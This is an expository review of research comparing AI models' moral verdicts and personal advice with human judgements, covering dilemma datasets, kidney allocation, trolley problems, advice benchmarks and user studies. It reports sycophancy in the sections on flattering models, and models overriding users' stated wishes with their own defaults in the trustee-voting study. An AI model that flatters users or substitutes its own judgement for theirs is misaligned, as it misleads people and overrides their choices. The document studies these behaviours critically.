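*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected everyday moral dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. For example, one poster had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school.

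Models are trained on Reddit data, so a model might repeat the forum's verdict on a post from memory instead of judging the post itself. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts in neutral language, then asked it three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it answered no every time. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgement labels the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and gives a reason.

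Ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers measured the distributional gap, which is the difference between people's and models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts. They also tried a panel that mixed answers from all ten models. The last two rows of the table, which are not from the study, show what two simple rules would score, given that the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each consensus level from 50% to 100%.

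| | Average gap | Gap where people were about evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Panel of ten models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |
| Always giving the majority's answer | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |
| Answering "acceptable" exactly half the time | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |

Among single models, the GPT models had the smallest gaps. The Claude models had gaps of 0.29 to 0.33, and the rest had gaps of 0.31 to 0.34. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't narrow the gap.

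The average gap is hard to interpret, because a rule that always sides with the majority and a rule that ignores the dilemma would both score about 0.25. Comparing dilemmas by how much people agreed on them is more informative. The models came close to people on clear cases and differed more on contested ones, where Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often repeated a single verdict, usually "acceptable". The wider gap on contested cases is therefore not evidence that the models sided with the minority more often.

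Like the voters on chatbot comparison sites, the commenters chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of the public. The filter removed more than nine in ten dilemmas, so those left may be unusual. The commenters read the original posts while the models read retellings, so missing details could explain some of the gap. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

### Sampling value profiles

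The reasons people and models gave differed more than their verdicts might suggest. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the moral values in each reason, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared in both lists. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

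The researchers tried to make the models' answers more varied by giving them different values to reason from, a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They first counted how often commenters mentioned each value overall. For each topic, they then estimated a separate set of frequencies:

topic frequencies ~ Dirichlet(α × overall frequencies), with α = 10

A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of shares that add up to 1. A higher α keeps each topic closer to the overall pattern. Before each answer, the method randomly draws a few moral values according to their frequencies in the topic, weights them by importance and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by them. One answer might rest mainly on honesty and respect, and the next on care.

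This reduced the average gap from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8. Russo and colleagues report the change as a 64.3% improvement, which is the share of the panel's gap that disappeared. The top ten values' share of mentions also fell, from 81.6% to 51.3%.

On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly low because even a model that drew 32 answers at random from exactly the right split would miss by about 7 points on an evenly divided dilemma. The value frequencies also came from the same commenters whose verdicts the model had to match. They described whole topics rather than single dilemmas, so they could not reveal individual answers, but a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing. Someone who asks for advice once would still get a verdict based on one randomly drawn set of values, and would see none of the variety.

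### Declining to choose

People also vary more than models when they allocate kidneys. Dickerson and colleagues posed 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while models did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time, depending on the model.

Some models ranked the patients almost entirely by one attribute. In a separate set of 28 comparisons, 289 people generally gave age more weight than drinking, but would still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. All the models agreed with people about the two strongest and two weakest candidates, and differed from them only in the middle of the ranking, where one advantage has to be weighed against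 another.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios and models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. A person who flips a coin may be undecided, or may think neither patient has the better claim. When a model picks a patient every time, its answers don't show that many people would hesitate.

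Training on people's choices helped only partly. The researchers trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on new decisions by the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%. Two simple statistical models trained on the same decisions also reached about 77%, so much of the remaining error may come from people disagreeing with one another. The trained language models learned to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as people. When a model flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient more than 60% of the time, and when the person flipped a coin, the model picked a patient more than 75% of the time.

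### Agreeing about blame but not about treatment

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested whether models that blame a patient as much as people do also treat the patient as people would. The 12 models, seven of them run both with and without extended reasoning, read about two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The human answers came from an earlier study that used the same scenarios.

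People and models gave nearly the same average rating for patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But when asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B and the rest left it to chance. Models chose patient A in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without. Most models left it to chance nearly every time.

So here the models consistently took a position that about 29% of people held, which goes further than overstating the majority's view. They also rated deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Models that rated patient B highly responsible usually mentioned that responsibility in their written reasoning but gave priority to equal treatment. Many ethicists would defend that position, so the mismatch with the majority is not necessarily a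 moral error.

The two models that stood out didn't match people either. Llama 4 Scout chose patient A almost every time and never left the decision to chance. GPT-5.4-mini was closest to people overall, but gave the kidney to patient B in about 20% of answers.

The models would leave the decision to chance in this study but avoided flipping a coin in the earlier kidney study, probably because of how the patients differed. In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, drinking and dependents, which gave the models a basis for choosing. In the newer study, the patients were medically alike and differed only in past behaviour, which the models didn't treat as a reason to choose one over another. The wording doesn't explain the difference, since Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they tried the words "flip a coin".

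Whether patient B had known the risks also affected models' answers more than people's, which barely changed. When answering without reasoning, models chose patient A 37.4% of the time if patient B knew the behaviour could damage the kidneys, and 12.6% of the time if patient B had no easy way to find out.

### Why matching average ratings isn't enough

A model can match people's average judgement and still make a different decision, as with the near-identical blame ratings of 4.42 and 4.43. Correlations can also hide disagreement. When people rate simple acts such as stealing from a friend or helping a stranger, most of the variation is between obviously bad and obviously good acts. A model that can tell these apart will get a high correlation even if it disagrees with people on the hard cases.

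A model's moral ratings can correlate with people's at more than 0.99 even if it takes the opposite side on every contested act. Suppose people rate 100 acts from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good). They give 45 acts −4 and 45 acts +4. The other ten are contested, with five averaging +0.5 and five averaging −0.5. A model that copies the human ratings for the 90 clear acts but reverses the sign for the ten contested ones would have a correlation this high.

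Averages also leave out disagreement within a population. PsyPost describes a study in which GPT models estimated how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate moral statements from one to five. Even perfect estimates wouldn't show how people in each country split on a dilemma, or what the models themselves would advise.

### Runaway trolleys and driverless cars

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it toward one person, who will die instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. People generally approve of pulling the lever more than of pushing the man, even though both acts kill one person to save five.

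Models can differ widely on trolley problems. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each question to two OpenAI models 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, in 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini recommended it 40.1% of the time and refused to reply 33.1% of the time. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's on trolley problems and similar conflicts.

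The Moral Machine experiment allows a broader comparison. It collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Researchers use the answers to estimate how strongly each of nine factors affects the choice, such as a character's age or whether the character is crossing legally. If people spare the young in 70% of cases and the elderly in 30%, the effect of age is 0.4. A model's distance from people combines the differences on all nine factors:

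D = √( (m_1 − h_1)² + (m_2 − h_2)² + … + (m_9 − h_9)² )

Here m is the strength of a factor for the model and h is its strength for people. A model can favor the same side as people on every factor and still be far from them if it never makes exceptions. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) found something like this in four early models. They broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to apply them more rigidly.

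Larger models match people's moral judgments more closely. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models and found that closed models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were fairly close to people. Updates didn't reliably bring a model closer. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) extended the comparison to 75 model versions and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from people's judgments by about 21%. Size explained about half of the variation. Models that reason before answering were also closer, especially among small models, but in the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, reasoning didn't bring models' decisions closer to people's.

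*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how much models and a nationally representative group of people rely on broad moral concerns, and found that the differences grew as models became more capable. The car dilemmas involve a few stark trade-offs, so progress on them may not carry over to how a model weighs moral concerns in general.

Takemoto measured distance from a worldwide average, which can hide differences between countries. In the original experiment, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Muslim-majority countries than in the rest of the world. A larger model could therefore be closer than a smaller one to the worldwide average but further from the preferences of people in one of these countries.

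*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* tested whether results from the Moral Machine hold up when the set-up changes, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". Takemoto's 2026 study gave every model the same prompts, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show that their preferences would stay the same if the wording changed.

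### Doing nothing and saying no

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* explains a study of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 using a dilemma in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is contradictory.

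*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the models it tested favoured inaction more than a representative sample of Americans did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the researchers reversed the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder used only 13 dilemmas to measure the preference for inaction, and none of the models they tested is current.

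In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. A friend offers to put it down, and the model must say whether the driver should ask the friend to go ahead. In the reversed version, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. If the model answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

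Eight models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma in 6% to 55% of pairs. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so in 6% to 25% of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates of double inaction but was still inconsistent, because it chose to act in both versions in 23% of pairs.

The models favoured inaction more often on contested dilemmas. To build the test, Lee and colleagues had a model judge each scenario from five philosophical positions and kept those on which the positions conflicted. The eight models chose inaction twice in about 30% of these pairs on average, compared with 12% in a sample of the scenarios left out. People also often judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. The researchers didn't give the test to people, so it can't show whether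 these models favour inaction more than the majority does.

Asking a model to think before answering, or to state a moral principle first, usually reduced its preference for inaction. Asking it for a tentative answer and then an argument against that answer increased the preference on average, perhaps because the model went on to defend its first choice.

The newest models' yes-or-no answers still depend on wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 dilemmas. Huang asked whether the models approved or opposed an action, changed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The study aimed to find out what sways the models, not how closely they match people.

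On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no, but when it answered with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Reasoning weakened many of these biases but didn't remove them all. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting.

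Huang describes the influence of wording with a formula for the probability that a model endorses an action:

P(endorse) = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m) / s))

θ is the model's own leaning, measured separately with rating scales, m is the push from the wording and s is how gradually the answer changes as the leaning does. The plus sign applies to one wording and the minus sign to its reverse. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. A model with a strong leaning of 0.8 endorses the action more than 99% of the time under either wording. One with no leaning endorses it 88% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. A test made up of clear cases could therefore miss a bias that decides the answer to a hard one.

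Much of this problem disappears when models answer in their own words. Huang had models state their decisions freely, then had two other models record which action each had chosen. When both recording models found a clear decision, they never recorded opposite choices. The decisions correlated strongly with the leanings measured with rating scales, typically at 0.87. Free text is also closer to how people use chatbots, since few users ask for a one-word answer to a moral problem.

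## Do models give the long-term advice that most people would endorse?

Unlike a moral verdict, advice has results, and the results of a career or money decision may take years to appear. Suppose a 35-year-old asks a model whether to put her savings into a pension or spend them on a year of travel. Most people might tell her to choose the pension, but she has wanted to travel since college and would be happiest to be told to go. Which choice turns out better depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether she can find work afterward and how healthy she will be at 65.

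A model that recommends the pension would give the advice most people endorse, but it would disappoint the user and could still be wrong about what is good for her. Researchers have mostly measured what people would advise or what users like. Few have followed people after they received advice, and none of the studies below did so for more than a few weeks.

### When most people agree

The choice between a pension and travel is adapted from the rater instructions for STAR, the test introduced in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. The researchers took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and had a model turn each into 16 requests for advice. Each request has two courses of action, one in keeping with the statement and one against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers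 kept the 2,262 that all three approved.

Ten people then chose the better action in each scenario. They came from a pool of 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK. Each of 25 models gave 20 free-text replies per scenario, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded which action each reply recommended. A model matched the majority if it tended to recommend the action that most raters chose.

When 80% to 89% of raters agreed, the percentage of scenarios in which the large models matched the majority was still only in the low to mid 80s. Small models often did little better than chance. Noise in the panels explains only a small part of these mismatches. If every level of public support is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the majority in a panel that splits eight to two will differ from the public majority about 3% of the time, which is far less often than the large models missed.

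The researchers give three examples:

| Request | Raters' preference | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule | Wait, and probably miss the deal (100%) | Grok 4: book now |
| A manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is | Hide the fear (90%) | Claude Sonnet 4: admit it |
| A colleague is spreading damaging lies, in an office that dislikes conflict | Confront the colleague immediately (80%) | Gemini 3 Flash: let it go |

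In these misses, Grok's advice was bolder than the raters' and Gemini's was more cautious. Grok's reply included the argument that the user could adjust their schedule or finances later. That might work for a schedule, but finances are harder to adjust if the user turns out to have no savings.

A model's description of its general approach is a poor predictor of its advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but on scenarios where fewer than 70% of raters agreed, most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

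### When people are split

When raters were evenly divided, on average more than 91% of a single model's repeated replies favoured the same action. Chance alone would produce some agreement, since on average about 59% of 20 coin flips land on the more common side. The researchers also took one reply from each of ten models from different families. On average, more than 83% of these replies favoured the same action, compared with about 62% for ten coin flips. Someone who asks a second model for another opinion will therefore often get the same one.

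These figures apply to users who insist on a straight answer. The researchers told the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise tended to present both options as possible. A longer reply might have told the user that reasonable people disagree, which could be more useful than either recommendation. The raters could call the two actions about equally good, but did so only 7% of the time.

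Nobody acted on the advice, so STAR can't show whether the raters or the models were right. Someone who booked the Iceland trip might have had the money and loved it. Many of the scenarios are about handling friends, colleagues and feelings, where the consequences may not last long. A model that often agrees with the raters on these wouldn't necessarily give good advice about pensions.

### Choosing between whole lives

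In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story describes a whole life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, income and age at death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and lifespan. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. GPT-5.4 then made the same choices, both with and without reasoning first.

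Two people who saw the same pair of lives picked the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's pick about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. As in the earlier comparisons between one model and one person, the model's rate may be higher simply because it sided with the majority more consistently than individual people did.

To find out how often it did, the researchers had to separate careless answers from real differences in taste. They showed some people the same pair again about four weeks later, and 74% made the same choice. If people answer at random a share n of the time, the correlation between their two answers is:

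correlation = (1 − n)²

The correlation was 0.49, so n, the share of random answers, is about 30%. The remaining disagreement between people must come from their preferences. The researchers estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% the other, but random answers make the split look like 71 to 29.

With that much noise and disagreement, even a model that always knew the majority's preference would match a random person only about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 came close to this limit. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so either figure could be below 70% or as high as 100%.

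A model can choose the same life as most people while weighing income and length of life differently. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its choices implied an income value for a longer life more than twice the value implied by people's choices. When it answered directly, the value was within 50% of people's. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of which life people would pick but made its trade-off between money and years less like theirs. Telling the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes to work, money and risk didn't meaningfully help.

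This is good evidence that a model can recognise which lives Americans find attractive. The survey results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 made its choices, so it can't have memorised them. But the researchers tested whether a model's choices reveal people's preferences, and didn't ask it for advice. The stories also include how everything turned out, whereas the woman with the savings has to choose without knowing whether she will live to 60 or 90. A model that can predict which finished life she would prefer may still be wrong about her chances of getting it.

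### Deciding what is best for someone

A model could try to give advice that serves people's long-term interests, even when these conflict with what they say they want. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, describe this using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the voters would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee approach in 1774, arguing that representatives owe voters their judgement as well as their effort.

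The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 Americans with varied backgrounds. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on policies for each of them. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. One of the two ways the researchers combined these scores was:

total benefit = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

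Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α sets how much the future counts. At α = 1, all 30 years count equally, while at α = 0.5, each five-year period counts half as much as the one before.

The same method could apply to the savings decision. Suppose a model gives travel a score of 80 for the first five years and 50 for each later period, and gives the pension 50 and then 60. At α = 1, the pension has the higher total, 350 to 330. At α = 0.5, travel does, by about 128 to 108. The scores for each period are the same in both cases, so the advice reverses only because the future gets less weight, and facts about pensions can't determine what that weight should be.

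When the models gave more weight to the long term, their votes on contested policies moved towards their own default positions. According to *From Delegates to Trustees*, GPT-4o's predictions of how people would vote matched its default 63% of the time, and its votes for their long-term good matched it 83% of the time. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% across the four models. The shift was very uneven:

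| Invented voters | Predicted votes that matched the model's default | Votes for their long-term good that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The risk of paternalism is clearest in long-term advice. A model that acts for people's own good most often overrules those who disagree with it most, and it may do so on questions that experts haven't settled.

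The case for a trustee is stronger on issues where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100% when the models considered long-term interests. But the models' defaults matched expert opinion on all five such issues in the study, so any shift towards the experts was also a shift towards the default. A better test would use issues on which a model's default is wrong. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o mini matched the experts less often in its trustee votes than in its predictions, mainly because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

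The study involved no real people, so it can't show whether the predictions were accurate or whether anyone would accept being outvoted in this way. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking people, and telling users when a model puts its own judgement ahead of their wishes. Voting on public policy also differs from personal advice, which the user can ignore.

### What people like to hear

People often rate models' advice above other people's. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Chahal and colleagues took 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources and counselling, and didn't know which responses came from people and which from models. The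 researchers call the raters experts but acknowledge that they may not be.

The raters ranked both models' replies above both comments. They then ranked the replies again, imagining that the person followed the advice for a few months, and the models' lead grew. The raters were judging long-term benefit rather than measuring it, and they weren't the people with the problem.

A second experiment suggests that the advice people consider most effective overall can differ from the advice they consider most beneficial in the long term. The researchers had a model revise the top Reddit comments and GPT-4o's replies, sometimes guided by the first raters' suggestions. Reddit comments revised without those suggestions came first for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o's revised replies came first for long-term benefit. Only 49 people took part, and length may have affected their choices, since the revised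 Reddit comments averaged 317 words and the originals 113.

Flattery is a clearer case of advice that people like but that may not be good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where the forum had blamed the poster.

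To see how this affects users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that didn't automatically take their side. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

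A user who feels less need to apologise hasn't necessarily had bad advice, since some people apologise too readily. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and nobody heard the other side. They measured intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know who later apologised. A separate experiment with invented conflicts avoids part of this problem, because Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattery had a larger effect in that experiment, lowering willingness to make amends by about 1.5 points.

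Most people may choose a flattering model even after trying others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled models: one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often said its advice was the most objective. In another experiment from the study, people rated the flattering and neutral models about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

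A developer could therefore match the majority preference by making a model more flattering, without improving its advice. The woman with the savings might well prefer the model that recommends travel, but that model would probably recommend the pension if she wanted to hear that instead.

### What happens afterwards

People can also prefer a model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They preferred a model's advice to a person's, but neither changed how they split the money.

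People seem readier to follow advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The first figure therefore partly reflects how readily people report following any suggestion.

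More than 60% of participants said they had followed advice that a model classed as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most serious problems had done so. Of the three topics, participants reported following career advice least, at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user raised the overall rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The trial detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. Discussing a personal problem briefly lowered well-being, but by the follow-up there was no difference from the hobby group. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because one conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and a sensible career move can make the first few weeks harder. Since the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show how either group would have done with a friend's advice or with no advice.

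In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had information from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. All three groups came to see the model as more competent and useful, and grew more inclined to take its advice. At first, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalised model than from the unpersonalised one, perhaps because they found it intrusive when a model seemed to know them already.

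By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Their comfort with asking people fell in two of the groups, but not in the group whose model used the questionnaire. Every participant talked to a model, so some of these changes could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

The longest experiment in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no AI, while those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with a model every other day. Users of the flattering model ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference in satisfaction would grow, fade or eventually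 damage a friendship.

None of these studies followed people for much longer than three weeks. That may be enough to learn whether someone had an awkward conversation with their boss, but not whether they should have changed careers. To test advice like the pension recommendation, researchers would have to assign people to different advisers, record their decisions, and check on their finances, health and satisfaction years later, by which time developers would have replaced the model many times.

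Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers rely on users' immediate approval partly because later outcomes are slow and hard to observe. They want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, and to judge it by outcomes such as users' progress towards their goals and regret about their decisions. To avoid paternalism, they would let users choose whether the model carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The model would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it. A model that keeps assuring people they chose well might reduce their regret without improving their choices, so regret would need careful measurement.

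## Is the gap between domains due to the subject or to human disagreement?

The scores reported so far seem to put grammar first, code in the middle and jokes last. RoBERT agreed with Romanian speakers on 90% of sentence pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B predicted 66.2% of BigCodeArena's votes, and Claude Opus 4.5 picked the same Cards Against Humanity card as the player 18% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 50% on the sentences, about 33% on the code votes and 10% in the card game. A fairer figure is the share of the available improvement over guessing:

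share = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

If the ceiling is 100% in every domain, the shares are 80%, 49% and 9%. The order is the same, but the actual ceilings are lower. The ceiling for the Romanian sentences is about 96%, which raises RoBERT's share from 80% to 87%. Nobody knows the ceiling for the card game. If it were 20%, Claude's share would rise from 9% to 80%, and disagreement among people about jokes would explain nearly the whole gap between grammar and jokes.

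Other differences between studies are harder to correct. WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs with a clear winner, while the kidney studies were designed to find hard choices. Some researchers asked one person per question and others asked 50. The models range from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 5. The choice of statistic also affects the result. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges' scores for emotional-support conversations with people's ratings. They found a correlation of about 0.40 with one formula and 0.15 with another that handles tied ratings better.

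Studies that apply one method to several tasks avoid some of these problems.

### Predicting answers to many kinds of question

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts questions from 20 existing datasets into a single multiple-choice format. Some ask people what they would do, some ask them to describe themselves or judge something, such as how funny a joke is, and some are quiz questions. In one question, a train will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill two. The respondents came from more than 130 countries. The 45 models had to predict what share of people would choose each option, not choose one themselves.

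The score compares a model's error with the error of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform guess))

TV is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that only matches the uniform guess scores 0. If 80% of people would divert the train, the uniform guess is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts either 62% or 98% is off by 18 points and scores 40. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero on questions where people are evenly split.

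Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on SimBench at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Larger models generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher. Extra reasoning barely changed the results. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge but only 0.48 with a mathematics contest, so predicting people may depend more on knowing about them than on solving problems.

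The top five models did best at predicting answers to opinion surveys. They did less well on choices between gambles and on the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. They often did worse than the uniform guess on joke ratings, belief in conspiracy theories, and willingness to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models poor at predicting attitudes it discourages. That could explain the results for conspiracy theories and manipulation, but less obviously those for jokes.

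Human disagreement can also lower the score directly. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on every question in one dataset and 60 to 40 in another, and a model's predictions are off by 10 points in both. The uniform guess is off by 40 points in the first, so the model scores 75. In the second, the uniform guess is off by only 10 points, so the model scores 0. A low score on jokes could mean that the model predicts joke ratings badly, or that the ratings are so spread out that a uniform guess is hard to beat. The distances used to calculate the scores would separate these possibilities better than the scores do.

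### Correct answers and favourite answers

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reward models on two kinds of choice. The first was RewardBench 2, which concentrates on correctness. In most of its questions, a model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. The second was a set of votes from LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, on pairs of replies to creative and everyday requests that don't call for technical accuracy. Guessing there would score 50%.

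The reward models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but only between 60.0% and 68.7% on the everyday votes. One Skywork model scored 71.8% on RewardBench 2 and a Tulu model scored 59.0%, but on the everyday votes they scored 62.1% and 62.3%. Two annotators checked 50 of the everyday pairs and found both replies acceptable in more than 92% of them. Being better at spotting correct answers helped little with predicting which of two acceptable replies someone would prefer.

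Jia and colleagues attribute the low scores to human disagreement. They cite earlier studies in which people agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time, and note that no reward model scored above 70%. But a perfect predictor of the majority can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. At those rates of agreement, it could score from 70% to 89%, so the best reward model could be almost at the highest possible score or 20 points below it. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities because each pair has only one vote.

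### When the gap depends on the statistic

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts compared pairs of research plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. One plan in each pair came from an ordinary model and the other from a version the researchers had trained to write better plans. Three LLM judges compared the same plans. The table shows how often each judge matched the experts' majority on two of the criteria, with kappa in brackets.

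| Judge | Meets the requirements | Clear to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 83.6% (0.33) | 65.8% (0.33) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% (0.26) | 50.0% (0.09) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.0% (−0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) |

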